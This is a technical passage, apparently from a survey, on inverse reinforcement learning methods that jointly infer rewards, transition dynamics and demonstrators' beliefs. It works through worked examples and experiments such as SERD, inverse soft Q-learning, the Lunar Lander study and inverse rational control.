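In *Simultaneous estimation of rewards and dynamics from noisy expert demonstrations*, Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) extended this to unknown transitions. They replaced the squared differences with the likelihood and added the transition parameters. They also had the learner estimate the noise level, or temperature (1/β). The derivative of log π(a|s) with respect to the temperature is the policy's average Q* in state s minus Q*(s,a), all divided by the temperature squared. If the demonstrator mostly chooses actions with Q* above the policy's average, the learner lowers the temperature.

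The Q-gradient keeps its three parts, but the third follows only the best action in the next state:

∂Q*(s,a) = ∂R(s,a) + γ Σ ∂P(s'|s,a) V*(s') + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) ∂Q*(s', best action)

This reduces the computation in each round, since the learner no longer averages over next actions. On the 20-by-20 grid, the number of operations falls from 4 million to 800,000. But an action that is never the best one now affects only the choices in its own state.

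The two-state process shows the difference. With p = 0.5, action a is the best one, so V*(1) = 5 + 0.3 × V*(1), which gives 7.14. The value of state 1 doesn't depend on p at all, whereas in the soft model its slope was 1.24. Only Q*(1,b) responds, with a slope of 0.9 × (10 − 7.14) = 2.57. If the temperature is 1, the observed share of 66.4% implies

0.682 = 0.9 × (2/3 − p) × 2.86, so p = 0.40

The soft model gave 1/3 from the same data, so what the learner infers about the world depends on the choice rule. In this process, the learner can't tell from the choices alone which rule is right.

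Optimal values also have kinks. V*(1) stays at 7.14 while p is below 2/3. Above 2/3, b becomes the best action, and V*(1) rises with a slope that starts at 3.67. At 2/3, the two actions tie and there is no single derivative. Neu and Szepesvári prove that such points are rare. If the reward changes at a limited rate with its parameters, Q* can change at most 1/(1 − γ) times as fast, so it is differentiable almost everywhere by Rademacher's theorem. Herman's proof for the joint problem also requires the transition probabilities to change at a limited rate. At a tie, the algorithm can follow any of the best actions, which gives a subgradient, a slope that is valid on one side of the kink.

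Herman expects the soft version to be more stable and to generalise better, because its gradient covers a wider range of states and actions. The exponential choice rule could be wrong for either kind of demonstrator, because it gives some probability even to absurd actions that a person may never take. The learner can use any other differentiable rule by changing the gradient of the policy.

In every version of the method, the result of a plain gradient step depends on how the learner writes the parameters. In the worked step, p moved from 0.50 to 0.41, but if the learner instead gives each of b's two outcomes an energy, the same step size moves p only to 0.489. Neu and Szepesvári addressed this with the natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the policy rather than the parameters. With very small steps, the sequence of policies is then the same under any parameterization.

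They tested this on a 10-by-10 grid with known transitions and five reward features. With the original features, the plain gradient had a slightly lower average policy error than the natural gradient, 0.001 against 0.005. When they mixed the features with a random matrix, the plain gradient's error rose to 0.026, while the natural gradient's was zero to four decimal places. With random noise added to the features, the error was 0.138 for the plain gradient and 0.016 for the natural gradient. RPROP, a method that adapts the step size for each parameter separately, was nearly as robust as the natural gradient, with an error of 0.020 on noisy features. In joint estimation, reward weights and energies can have very different scales, so a single hand-picked step size is probably a poor choice too.

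### Why one run is not enough

Matching the demonstrator's feature totals under known transitions is a convex problem, so all solutions a gradient method finds are equally good. Joint estimation is not convex, even in the two-state process with the soft policy.

At c = 0.35 and p = 2/3, both states have the same value, so changing where b leads makes no difference. The two actions also lead to state 2 equally often, so changing the reward affects them equally. Both slopes are therefore zero and the algorithm stops, although the model predicts a only half the time. A small move in the right direction would improve the fit, but the zero gradient doesn't show which direction that is.

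Something similar happens if the learner starts with no information. Suppose all rewards are zero, every action leads to every state with equal probability, every state offers the same number of actions, and the features depend only on the state. Then all actions are interchangeable and all states are equally good, so the choices contribute nothing to the gradient for any parameter. This is a good reason to start from transition counts and non-zero reward weights.

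The larger difficulty is that the two explanations found earlier, with c positive and p below 2/3 or c negative and p above 2/3, lie in separate regions. Any continuous path between them passes through c = 0, where the model predicts *a* at most 56% of the time, whatever p is. A method that only takes small uphill steps therefore can't get from one explanation to the other.

The starting point therefore determines which explanation the learner finds. From c = 1 and p = 0.5, the slope of p is −0.18, as in the worked step. From c = −1 and the same p, the slope of p is +1.49, while the slope of c is only 0.16. With small steps, p rises past 2/3 long before c reaches zero, and the run ends with estimates under which the demonstrator prefers state 1.

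The analyst should run the algorithm from several starting points, varying the initial reward weights and the initial transition probabilities of actions that the data rarely cover, and compare the final likelihoods. The analyst can discard a run whose likelihood is clearly below the best, because it has stopped too early or at a poor local optimum. If several runs reach the same likelihood with different parameters, the analyst should keep all of them, because choosing one would hide the fact that the others fit the data equally well.

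## Priors, overfitting and test results of the tabular method

In the two-state process, the gradient search stopped at one of many equally good solutions. A prior can break such ties because it adds a term to the objective that depends only on the parameters. It can also limit overfitting, since joint estimation has many more parameters than ordinary inverse reinforcement learning and may fit them to chance patterns in a short log.

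The user has to choose a prior and a weight λ for it. Herman describes four priors and uses all but the L1 penalty in experiments with the tabular form of the method, which works through a finite list of states and actions.

### Four priors

The L1 penalty subtracts λ times the sum of the parameters' absolute values from the objective. It tends to set some parameters to exactly zero, so the inferred reward depends on only a few features. The L2 penalty instead uses the square root of the sum of the parameters' squares, which shrinks all the parameters together. The L2 penalty kept the rewards finite in the two-state simulation.

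Either penalty can also apply to the energies that determine the transition probabilities. Herman expects an L1 penalty on these energies to produce deterministic transitions. This seems doubtful, because both penalties are smallest when every energy is zero, which makes all outcomes equally likely.

The entropy prior applies only to transitions. It adds λ times the entropy of each action's next-state distribution, which favours spread-out outcomes over near-certain ones.

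The divergence penalty keeps the transition model P near a reference model Q, usually the initial estimate from the recorded counts. For each state and action it subtracts λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ Q(s'|s,a) log(Q(s'|s,a) / P(s'|s,a))

This is zero when the two models agree, and it grows without limit as P approaches zero for an outcome that has positive probability under Q. With λ = 0, this term does not constrain joint estimation. As λ goes to infinity, the transition estimates can't move from their initial values, and the method becomes two-stage estimation.

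To compare the priors, Herman takes an action with two outcomes, assigns each outcome an energy, and, in place of data, requires the squared energies to sum to 1. The table shows which probabilities each prior favours under this constraint.

| Prior | Favoured probabilities of the two outcomes |
|---|---|
| L1 | 73% and 27%, either way round |
| L2 | No preference: anything from 80–20 to 20–80 |
| Entropy | 50% and 50% |
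| Divergence from a 90–10 reference | 80% and 20%, the closest the constraint allows |

### How much a prior should count

A divergence penalty with weight λ has the same effect as λ extra tries of the action, with outcomes in the proportions of Q, so a weight of 5 counts as five imaginary tries. The penalty's slope with respect to the energy of an outcome is λ(Q − P), and the slope from the recorded transitions is the outcome's count minus the count that P predicts. Adding the two gives the slope that the learner would get from the recorded and extra tries together. The gradient in Herman's thesis has the wrong sign for the penalty term and would push the model away from Q. The penalty is a sum over all states and actions, so if 100 forest cells share one transition model, a weight of 1 counts as 100 tries.

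In the two-state process with the known reward, the demonstrator chooses *a* with probability 66.4%, but about one in seven logs of 20 choices will contain *a* 16 times or more. If *a* appears exactly 16 times, the estimate from the choices alone is that *b* leads to state 2 with probability 0.06, far below the true 1/3. A divergence penalty with a reference of 0.5 raises this estimate to 0.28 if its weight λ is 5 and to 0.41 if λ is 20. With an infinite weight, the estimate is 0.5. A moderate weight gives the most accurate estimate here, even though the reference is wrong.

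As the log grows, a prior with a fixed weight has less influence on this kind of error, but it still determines which of several equally good fits is selected. Suppose the reward is unknown again and the log is so long that the share of 66.4% is exact. Many pairs of c and P(2|1,b) still match that share. A tiny entropy prior on the outcomes of b selects a probability of 0.5 and c = 1.8, so the demonstrator appears to want state 2. A tiny L2 penalty on c alone selects the reward that is smallest in magnitude, which is c = −0.59 with a probability of 1, so the demonstrator appears to want to stay in state 1. More choices of the same kind won't change either answer, so the user needs a reason for the prior that comes from outside the demonstrations.

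When the believed and real transitions have separate parameters, a prior can also link the two by penalising differences between them. Herman proposed this but left it for future work. A method from 2023 uses a related prior that favours beliefs under which the recorded transitions are likely.

### Navigation on a satellite map

Herman and colleagues tested the soft version of SERD on a satellite photograph that they divided into 20 by 20 cells. An agent has to reach a goal, and at each step it can move in one of four directions or stay put. In the open, a move succeeds with probability 0.8 and goes to the left or right of the intended direction with probability 0.1 each. In forest, it succeeds with probability 0.3. Otherwise the agent stays put or ends up in one of the other three neighbouring cells, and each of these four outcomes has probability 0.175. A move takes the agent an average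 of 0.8 cells in the intended direction in the open but only 0.125 in forest, so a detour around the trees is often faster.

The reward depends on the cell's brightness, which is high on roads, and on whether the cell is the goal. Both features have a weight of 6, and the discount factor is 0.99. The learner has to find these two weights and nine transition models: one for each direction in each terrain, and one for staying put. Each model has five possible outcomes, so there are 45 energies. The researchers could have used fewer, since the four directions work alike, but they wanted a harder problem.

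The demonstrations came from a simulated agent that followed a soft policy and knew the real transitions. The tests compared joint estimation with the fixed-model method and relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning. All the methods began with the same smoothed transition counts and with random reward weights between −10 and 10. Relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning needs extra trajectories that the log didn't contain, so the researchers generated them from the estimated transitions and a policy that imitated the demonstrator.

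Even without a prior in this test, joint estimation gave new demonstrations a higher likelihood than either alternative did. The difference was statistically significant with more than 3 demonstrations (p < 0.05, Welch's t-test). Joint estimation's policy and transition model were also closer to the true ones. Relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning did worst, probably because it treats random transitions the same way as the extended 2008 formula.

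Herman and colleagues then transferred each inferred reward and transition model to a second map with the same two terrains in a different layout. Joint estimation again predicted the demonstrator best, and on this map its advantage was significant with more than 12 demonstrations.

Joint estimation seemed particularly useful when demonstrations were few, because the initial counts were then at their least accurate and only this method could correct them. Herman had suspected that so many parameters would lead to overfitting in this case. All forest cells share the same transition models, which probably also helped, because each forest energy has to fit choices from many parts of the map.

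These results show that the method works when its assumptions hold. The simulated agent followed exactly the choice rule that the learner assumed, and its beliefs were correct, so combining choices with recorded transitions couldn't bias the estimates. The learner was also given the locations of the forest cells. The robot in the carpet example went wrong because its model didn't distinguish carpet from other floor, and this test can't show whether joint estimation would work in that situation.

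Herman weighted the error in each transition estimate by how often the true demonstrator takes that action in that state, so large errors about avoided actions barely affect the accuracy scores. The published results also don't compare the inferred reward weights with the true value of 6, so the evidence that joint estimation improved the reward is indirect. The best evidence is the good predictions on the second map.

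### When the forest estimates went wrong

The policy-matching variant, for demonstrators who plan well but act noisily, was less reliable. Herman tested it on the same maps with a simulated demonstrator of that type, again without a prior. On the training map, it predicted the demonstrator's choices better than the alternatives did. But its transition estimates were worse than the simple counts it started from, and its predictions on the second map were poor.

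The errors were in the forest. The demonstrator rarely went there, so few recorded outcomes constrained the forest energies, and the algorithm adjusted them to make the choices on the training map more likely. An analyst who looked only at that likelihood would have thought the model was excellent.

Herman suggests that the soft version avoided this because its gradient depends on more of the map. In the policy-matching variant, if the best route avoids the forest, a forest energy affects only the few choices made inside the forest or leading directly into it, so the learner can distort that energy without worsening the fit elsewhere. The explanation is plausible, but no experiment isolated this cause.

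Adding priors fixed the problem. Herman put an entropy prior on the transitions and Gaussian priors, which penalise squared values, on the reward weights and the temperature. The variant then improved on the initial transition estimates and gave the best predictions on both maps. Herman and colleagues' conference paper, which introduced the variant, reports only results with these priors.

The entropy prior happened to suit this map well. A move in the forest has one outcome with probability 0.3 and four with probability 0.175, which gives an entropy of 98% of the maximum for five outcomes. The prior therefore pulled the least observed transitions towards almost exactly the right values. It would pull estimates away from the right values for an avoided action with a predictable outcome, such as the robot's step towards the stairs.

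Some of the variant's advantage over the other two methods also came from its choice rule, which, unlike theirs, didn't assume that the demonstrator takes its own future randomness into account. The experiment didn't include a comparison with policy matching under a fixed transition model, which would have shown how much of the gain was due to joint estimation.

### Human demonstrations in a simulated hallway

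People may not follow either choice rule, so Herman also tested the soft version on human demonstrations. The participants steered a simulated robot through a crowded hallway to a goal in a side corridor. The simulated pedestrians kept to the right. The shortest route ran diagonally across the hallway, but the participants all kept the robot on the right, moved with the crowd until an intersection, and crossed there.

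The learner's states are the cells of a coarse grid, and its actions are moving in four directions or waiting. A separate motion planner carries out each move and steers around people, so the outcome of a move depends on both the crowd and the planner. The learner fits separate transition models for moving with the crowd, moving against it, moving across it and standing still. The reward features are reaching the goal, keeping to the right and being close to a wall.

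Herman used twenty demonstrations for training, ten for testing and ten for a transfer task in which the robot started from a different part of the hallway. He trained on random subsets of the twenty and set aside 10–20% of each subset for validation. This time the method used a divergence penalty, and for each training set size Herman chose the penalty weight that maximized the likelihood of the validation demonstrations.

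Joint estimation predicted the participants' actions best on both the test and the transfer demonstrations. The fixed-model method came second when it maximised likelihood and third when it matched feature totals, and relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning came last. With at most twenty demonstrations, the choice between maximising likelihood and matching feature totals made a practical difference.

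In the tests with different penalty weights, a larger weight always made the transition model more accurate, but it improved the predictions of the participants' actions only when there were few demonstrations. On the transfer task, it no longer improved them once there were more than ten demonstrations. Herman explains this by suggesting that people don't quite follow a soft policy. If so, the learner can make the observed actions more likely by distorting the transitions, and a strong penalty prevents this. The user then has to decide whether accurate transitions or accurate predictions of behaviour matter more. Herman prioritised the predictions, and the accuracy of the transition model then hardly changed as the training set grew.

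In the same experiment, joint estimation also gave a more accurate transition model than the initial counts, which an infinite weight would return. This is compatible with the previous result if accuracy rises with the weight over the range that Herman tested and falls somewhere beyond it. The best weight for the transitions would then be large but finite, and validation on the participants' actions wouldn't find it.

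Herman measured accuracy against a model fitted to a larger set of demonstrations, including some in which the robot moved against the crowd. The score again gave more weight to frequent actions, so it mostly reflects how well the learner modelled moving with the crowd.

Herman then let the robot drive itself for up to seven minutes per run, using the models from the largest training sets. The robot arrived slightly sooner with the jointly estimated models, but the times were similar for all the methods, and some runs never reached the goal. The methods differed more clearly in how well they predicted arrival times. The distribution calculated from the jointly estimated model was very close to the one in the simulator, but for the other methods the two distributions differed strongly. Arrival times are a demanding test of a transition model because small errors in the chance that each move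 succeeds can add up over a long route.

The methods also differed in parts of the hallway that the participants had rarely or never visited. The policies from relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning drove the robot into corners and kept it there. Some fixed-model policies trapped the robot in a similar way, but in fewer places. With joint estimation, the robot went against the crowd if the goal was only a few steps away, and otherwise took a longer route with the crowd.

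However, one of the fixed-model policies was nearly the same as those from joint estimation, and Herman concludes that the fixed-model method also estimated the reward accurately. On this evidence, joint estimation is mainly worth the extra computation when the transition model is itself useful, for example in planning tasks with deadlines.

In the hallway test, real people replaced the simulated demonstrator, but the method still assumed that their beliefs were correct. A participant who is new to the robot may overestimate how often the crowd will block it. The shared transition model would then be a compromise between this mistake and the recorded outcomes. Neither experiment examined demonstrators with false beliefs, which Herman lists as an open problem.

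### Hard constraints instead of penalties

A penalty discourages some transition models without ruling them out. Benac, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning*, object that a model fitted this way has no guarantees, and that the gradient search is slow and prone to local optima. They work mainly with known rewards, and impose two conditions on the transitions. In each state, every action the demonstrator took must be worth at least ε more than every action it didn't take, and the actions it took must be within ε of one another in value. The user sets ε, which is easier to interpret than a penalty weight because it is in the same units as the reward.

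These conditions still leave infinitely many possible transition models, so Benac and colleagues also compute a posterior, a probability distribution over the models that remain possible given the data. They start from the distribution that the smoothed transition counts imply and keep only the models that satisfy both conditions. Drawing models at random and discarding those that violated the conditions was impractical because nearly all of them did, so they use a sampler that bounces off the boundary of the permitted region. The spread of the sampled models shows which transitions remain uncertain, while SERD returns a single estimate.

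Benac and colleagues tested their approach on a grid world, ten random environments and intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure. They report that it consistently did better than the baselines, which included the transition-fitting part of SERD. An extension that also infers the reward performed similarly to the version given the true reward.

But the conditions depend heavily on which actions happen to appear in the log. Suppose a demonstrator considers two actions nearly equal and takes one of them 66% of the time. If the log has three visits to that state, the other action has a 29% chance of being missing. The method would then require the missing action to be at least ε worse, whereas under a soft policy the three choices would be weak evidence.

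## Learning the demonstrator's beliefs on tasks with known rewards

When the reward is known, the choices in the two-state process fit only one belief about action b. A learner can use this to help infer an unknown reward on a new task. It first observes the demonstrator on tasks with known rewards and estimates the believed transitions from the demonstrator's choices. It then holds those beliefs fixed and infers the new task's reward as usual. Herman and colleagues point out that their framework covers the first step, since the learner can fix the reward weights and fit only the transition parameters.

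Take the earlier example, with a reward of −1 in state 1 and +1 in state 2, as the first task. The choices there gave P(2|1,b) = 1/3. In the second task the reward is −c in state 1 and +c in state 2, with c unknown, and the demonstrator chooses a 83.7% of the time. The log odds of a are now 1.64, and the earlier calculation gives

0.9 × (2/3 − P(2|1,b)) × (2c − 0.178)/0.7 = 1.64

Putting in 1/3 gives c = 2, so the demonstrator wants to reach state 2 and cares about it twice as much as in the first task.

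A learner that assumed the demonstrator's beliefs were correct could get this badly wrong. If b really leads to state 2 with probability 0.9, using 0.9 in the equation gives c = −2.6, which makes the demonstrator seem to want to stay in state 1.

Errors in the estimated beliefs carry over to the estimate of the new reward. With 100 choices in each task, the new task's choices alone would give c a standard error of about 0.3. The estimate of P(2|1,b) has a standard error of 0.09, which adds an error of about 0.5 to c. Extra data on the known task would therefore help more than extra data on the new task.

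The method also requires that the demonstrator's beliefs stay the same between tasks and that the known tasks involve the transitions that matter in the new one. For example, watching someone cross flat ground reveals little about what they expect to happen on stairs.

### Monkeys steering a cursor

*Learning an Internal Dynamics Model from Control Demonstration* (Golub, Chase and Yu, 2013) used known goals to infer a monkey's beliefs about the brain-machine interface it controlled, a device that turns brain activity into commands. The inferred beliefs differed from the interface's real dynamics and explained the recorded neural signals significantly better than those dynamics.

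Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, studied two monkeys in more detail. They recorded tens of neurons in each monkey's motor cortex, and a computer used the activity to move a cursor according to a linear rule:

x(t) = A x(t−1) + B u(t) + d

Here x is the cursor's position and velocity, and u is the recorded activity. The researchers chose A, B and d, so they knew the real transitions exactly. They also knew the goal, which was to hit a target on the screen.

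The monkeys saw the cursor with a delay, about 100 milliseconds for one and 133 for the other, so each had to predict the cursor's current position. Golub and colleagues assumed that each monkey predicted it using a rule of the same form but with its own values of A, B and d, and then aimed straight at the target from the predicted position. For each moment in the log, their algorithm starts from the last cursor position the monkey could have seen and applies the believed rule to the commands issued since. It then adjusts the believed values so that the predicted movements point at the target as closely as possible.

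Both monkeys hit nearly every target, on average in less than a second, but on some trials the cursor took a roundabout path. When the researchers interpreted the same neural commands with the fitted models, the average error in direction was about 65% smaller than the cursor's actual error (70% for one monkey and 59% for the other). Even on roundabout trials, most commands would have sent the cursor towards the target if the interface had worked as the monkey believed.

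The algorithm looks for a model under which the commands point at the target, so some improvement is guaranteed on the data used for fitting. Golub and colleagues therefore measured the errors on trials left out of the fit. The improvement disappeared when they shuffled the part of the neural activity that has no effect on the cursor, and also when they fitted the model to the cursor's velocity instead of the neural activity. Many patterns of activity move the cursor in the same way but would move it differently under the monkey's beliefs, so someone who watched only the cursor would probably have missed the false beliefs.

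A reviewer of *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control* asked whether the monkeys might simply have found some patterns of activity easier to produce than others. The paper partly answers this objection by showing that they could readily move the cursor in every direction. But a preference for less effort is part of the reward. If a monkey avoided tiring patterns and the model's reward included only reaching the target, the fit could wrongly explain that avoidance as a false belief about how neural activity moves the cursor.

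### Inverse soft Q-learning

The cursor experiment relied on a linear system and on a goal that made the right direction obvious. Reddy and colleagues developed inverse soft Q-learning for more general tasks. It assumes that the demonstrator follows a soft policy based on their beliefs about the transitions, and that the learner knows the real transitions.

SERD solves the soft Bellman equations again after every change to the parameters. Inverse soft Q-learning avoids this by treating the soft values as parameters too. For each task it keeps a separate estimate of Q, and all tasks share one model of the believed transitions. The soft Bellman error measures how far the two are from being consistent:

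δ(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Σ P(s'|s,a) (R(s,a,s') + γV(s'))

The learner then minimises

−Σ log π(a|s) + (ρ/2) Σ δ(s,a)²

The first sum runs over the recorded choices on all training tasks, and falls as Q explains them better. The second sum runs over all states and actions in every task, and falls as Q becomes more consistent with the known reward and the believed transitions. Reddy and colleagues set ρ, the weight on the second sum, to 0.002 in two of their experiments and 2 in another.

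A weight of 0.002 is so small that, in effect, the learner first matches Q to the choices and then finds the transitions that minimize the Bellman errors. Suppose the learner in the two-state process held P(2|1,b) at 0.5, which predicts that action a would be chosen 57.7% of the time. Changing Q to match the observed 66.4% would improve the log-likelihood by 1.6 for every 100 choices, while the resulting Bellman errors would add less than 0.0001 to the penalty.

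With a flexible enough belief model, the Bellman errors can fall to zero, and the believed transitions then explain the choices exactly. If the model is too simple, the mismatch stays in the Bellman errors and barely affects the likelihood, so an analyst who checks only how well the model predicts choices could miss a poor belief model.

Continuous states can't all be listed, so Reddy and colleagues compute the penalty on a sample of states and actions collected by acting randomly in the real environment. They also assume that the demonstrator expects each action to have only one outcome in a given state, which reduces the sum over next states to a single term.

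### Why one task is not enough

Even with a known reward, many beliefs can explain the choices on one task. Reddy and colleagues warn that the learner may end up with a model in which the next state is always the best one for that task, whatever the user does. Taken literally, this model would make all actions equally good, so it couldn't explain why the user prefers any of them. A slight variation could explain the preferences if the actions that the user often chooses lead straight to the target and the others lead somewhere a little worse. The user would then seem to believe, for example, that one step to the left jumps across the whole map.

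Observing the user on several tasks helps because their beliefs are the same in all of them. If the user presses "left" whenever the target is to the west, however far away it is, they can't believe that the button jumps to one particular target.

Reddy and colleagues tested this on a 7-by-7 grid with four actions, where any of the 49 cells could be the target. Each task provides at most 49 × 3 = 147 independent choice probabilities, so all 49 tasks together provide at most 7,203 equations. An unrestricted table of believed transitions has 49 × 4 × 48 = 9,408 unknowns. But the answer can still be unique if the user is certain where each action leads. The cell the user expects an action to reach is the target in one of the tasks. In that task, the action has the highest value any action can have, and an action can have that value only if the user is certain it reaches the target.

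The action-intent prior reduces the number of unknowns instead. It is the restriction described earlier, in which the user only confuses the effects of the available actions. The believed transitions are then

P_believed(s'|s,a) = Σ f(b|s,a) P_real(s'|s,b)

where the sum runs over all actions b, and f(b|s,a) is the degree to which the user expects a to work as b really does. The grid now has 49 × 4 × 3 = 588 unknowns, and four tasks provide as many equations.

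### Users with scrambled controls

The simulated users on the grid planned well but had the wrong beliefs about their controls. One user mixed up the four directions in the same way everywhere, so they might always expect "left" to move them down. Another user could mix them up differently from place to place. Reddy and colleagues recorded 1,000 demonstrations per task and measured how well the learned model predicted the next state that the user expected.

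Accuracy rose with the number of training tasks. A user's beliefs were much easier to learn when the scrambling was the same everywhere. The action-intent prior improved the estimates in that case, but had mixed effects when the scrambling varied from place to place.

The researchers then used the learned beliefs to infer unknown rewards. Each method estimated a reward for every cell from the confused user's demonstrations, and they measured how much true reward a policy planned with those estimates collected. Inverse reinforcement learning with the real transitions failed because it treated the user's mistakes as preferences. The same algorithm recovered accurate rewards when it used the beliefs learned on other tasks.

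A variant of SERD that inferred the reward and the beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than the two-step method. This is good evidence for the value of known tasks, but the comparison between the algorithms is unequal because the two-step method had already learned from demonstrations in which the user's goals were known. Reddy and colleagues note that their own algorithm could in principle be used with unknown rewards, but that this usually made the correct beliefs too difficult to learn.

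In a further test, a simulated user had to move an object with momentum to a target, but believed that the object had no inertia and that the arrow keys directly controlled its velocity. The user tended to overshoot the target and swing back and forth around it. The algorithm correctly recovered these beliefs from 49 tasks.

### A landing game with twelve people

To test whether real people's beliefs can be learned this way, Reddy and colleagues asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of the nine possible landing sites was a separate task. Participants practised for 9 to 18 rounds, then played 45 rounds alone and 45 with help from the computer, in varying order.

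The computer used the learned belief model to help the player, and it didn't need to be given the landing site. Whenever the player pressed a key, the computer predicted where the player expected the spacecraft to go, then carried out the action that would actually take it closest to that point.

The learned model had a slower game speed than the real game, which fits the way people often hit the ground as if they had underestimated gravity. With help, they landed successfully much more often and crashed much less (p < 0.0001 for both). Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. They also switched actions more often, 84 times a minute instead of 18.

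These results show that the learned model was useful, but are weaker evidence that it describes what people believed. The help reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, and a slower spacecraft is probably easier to land whatever the player believes. The study compared help with no help, but a comparison with help based on another model with slow dynamics would have shown how much the learned beliefs mattered. Players who understood the physics perfectly but reacted too slowly might also have behaved as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the full problem is too hard.

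The "known" reward is an assumption as well. In the game, it included penalties for speed and tilt, which some players may not have cared about. In the two-state process, suppose the learner assumes c = 1 but the demonstrator's true c is 1.5. The demonstrator then chooses action *a* 76% of the time, and the learner estimates the demonstrator's believed probability as 0.14 instead of 0.33. Giving people a goal makes their reward known only to the extent that they adopt the goal and care about nothing else.

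The belief models were also small. Reddy and colleagues put the limit at seven parameters for continuous tasks, although they list eight for their test with the moving object, and they write that larger models would need better priors. In the landing game, they began with seven physics settings but found that speed mattered far more than the other six. The model used to help each player was fitted to earlier participants' play, and a model fitted to the player's own rounds was the same. Perhaps all twelve people shared one mistake, or the estimates were too coarse to show their differences.

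Learned beliefs are also useful outside assistance. Reddy and colleagues mention that Rafferty and colleagues inferred students' misconceptions from their play in educational games and used those misconceptions to choose hints. That method picks from a fixed list of candidate beliefs, which makes it less general but avoids much of the ambiguity.

### Animals looking for hidden food

In all these tasks the demonstrator could see the state of the world, though sometimes with a delay. An animal looking for food often can't, so it has to act on a guess that changes as time passes and new evidence arrives. *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) introduced a method for this case that infers both the animal's costs and its beliefs about how the world works.

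Their example has two boxes in which food appears and disappears at random. Each box shows a colour that is an unreliable hint of whether it contains food. At each step the animal can press a button to open the box it is at, move, or wait. The method treats the animal's probability that each box contains food as part of the state, which turns the problem into an ordinary decision process. After opening a box, the animal knows the box is empty, and from then on its estimate depends on the colours it sees and the rates at which it believes food appears and disappears.

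The timing of button presses therefore carries information about those rates. Wu and colleagues simulated an agent that believed food appeared in one of the boxes with probability 0.2 per step and disappeared with probability 0.1, when the real probabilities were 0.15 and 0.05. If we ignore the colours, this agent overestimates the chance of new food five steps after emptying the box (55%, when the true chance is 50%) but underestimates it after twenty steps (67%, when the true chance is 74%).

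The learner observes the colours, the actions and the food that the agent gets, but not the agent's estimates, so it alternates between two steps. First, it uses the current parameter values to infer which estimates the agent probably had at each moment. Then it follows the gradient to parameters that make the actions and the changes in those estimates more likely. The gradient comes from a linear system much like the one in SERD, with the agent's estimates in place of ordinary states.

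After 5,000 time steps, the inferred parameters were close to the true ones, and an agent using them behaved very similarly to the original. The remaining errors reflect the familiar trade-off between rewards and beliefs. The inferred agent expected food to appear more often and disappear less often than the original did, which should have made it open the boxes more often, but its higher inferred penalty for pressing the button offset this.

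Two features of the task kept the trade-off small. The food's reward was fixed at 1, so the learner had to infer only the costs and a small bonus for resting. The learner was also given the structure of the task and had to estimate only a few numbers, which affected the agent's decisions in many situations. In 2020, Kwon and colleagues extended inverse rational control to continuous tasks.

Real animals may not fit the assumed model, and Kumar, Wu and colleagues (2019) warn in *Belief dynamics extraction* that this mismatch can bias the conclusions in unknown ways. They instead infer hidden states directly from the timing of behaviour, without assuming a reward or a plan. In monkeys searching for food in two boxes, they found groups of states that fit periods of expectant waiting. However, their method doesn't produce a reward or believed transitions that could predict behaviour on a new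 task.

Most of these methods also assume that the demonstrator's believed transitions don't change during data collection. That is doubtful for a beginner, who may correct a mistaken belief after a few crashes. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Schultheis (2025) argues that people often don't fully know their environment or follow a fixed policy, and develops inverse methods for people who keep learning and adapting.

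### What doctors avoid

Known rewards can also help a learner estimate the real transitions when the demonstrator understands them. Benac and colleagues' main case is intensive care, where they argue that doctors can often state the goal, such as stable blood pressure, but even experts find it hard to specify how the body responds to a treatment. Records contain few outcomes for treatments that doctors avoid, but the avoidance itself suggests that these treatments work less well.

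Their method, inverse transition learning, replaces the soft policy with the two conditions described earlier. Actions in the log must be within ε of each other in value, and at least ε better than actions that never appear. They prefer this because doctors often consider several treatments about equally good and don't rank the bad ones. They get a single estimate by solving a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem. An earlier version, *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning for Offline Settings* (2023), took the expert's policy as given, whereas the later one approximates it from the log.

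The two-state process shows how much depends on ε. If the demonstrator always chooses a and the reward is −1 in state 1 and +1 in state 2, the ordinary values of the states are 7.14 and 10. The conditions then require

2.57 × (2/3 − P(2|1,b)) ≥ ε

If b never appears in the log, the estimated probability that it leads to state 2 is at most 0.47 with ε = 0.5 and at most 0.28 with ε = 1. A single appearance of b changes the range for ε = 0.5 to between 0.47 and 0.93.

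The distribution over transition models that Benac and colleagues compute is also useful when the goal changes. For example, a hospital might want to know whether a model learned from treatments aimed at stable blood pressure is good enough to plan for a different outcome. In their tests, the uncertainty remaining in the distribution helped predict which new rewards the learned model would work well for.

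## Joint estimation in large and continuous problems

SERD computes a separate Q-gradient for every state and action, so it needs a complete list of both. That is easy on a 20-by-20 grid, but a robot's state usually consists of continuous quantities such as joint angles and speeds. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that researchers often use for testing, has 17 such quantities, and rounding each to ten levels would still give 10¹⁷ states. If the actions are continuous too, even the soft value of a single state requires an integral over all actions.

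Wei and colleagues adapted joint estimation to large and continuous problems in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They represented the reward, policy, soft values and transition model with neural networks, and replaced the exact gradients with averages over simulated trajectories.

### Gradients from simulated trajectories

The exact Q-gradient is the sum b + γMb + γ²M²b + …, where b is a parameter's immediate effect on an action's soft value and each multiplication by M moves one step into the future. A learner can estimate this sum by simulating trajectories from the given state and action with its current policy and transition model. It adds up the immediate effects along each trajectory, discounted by γ per step, and averages the totals. This average approaches the exact gradient as the number of trajectories grows.

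In the worked step on the two-state process, the exact slope of Q(1,b) was 2.42, and each choice of b contributed 1.86 before discounting. A simulated trajectory that moves to state 2 immediately gives a slope estimate of 1.86, while one that stays in state 1 and chooses b again gives at least 3.53. An estimate from one trajectory is typically off by about 1, so the average over 100 trajectories has a standard error of about 0.1.

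For a transition parameter, b is itself a sum over all possible next states. Wei and colleagues instead draw one next state from the model and compare its value with the average value the model predicts.

Since the slope of a logged choice compares the chosen action with the policy's average, the learner simulates two trajectories from each logged state, one starting with the demonstrator's action and the other with an action drawn from its own policy. The algorithm then repeats three updates:

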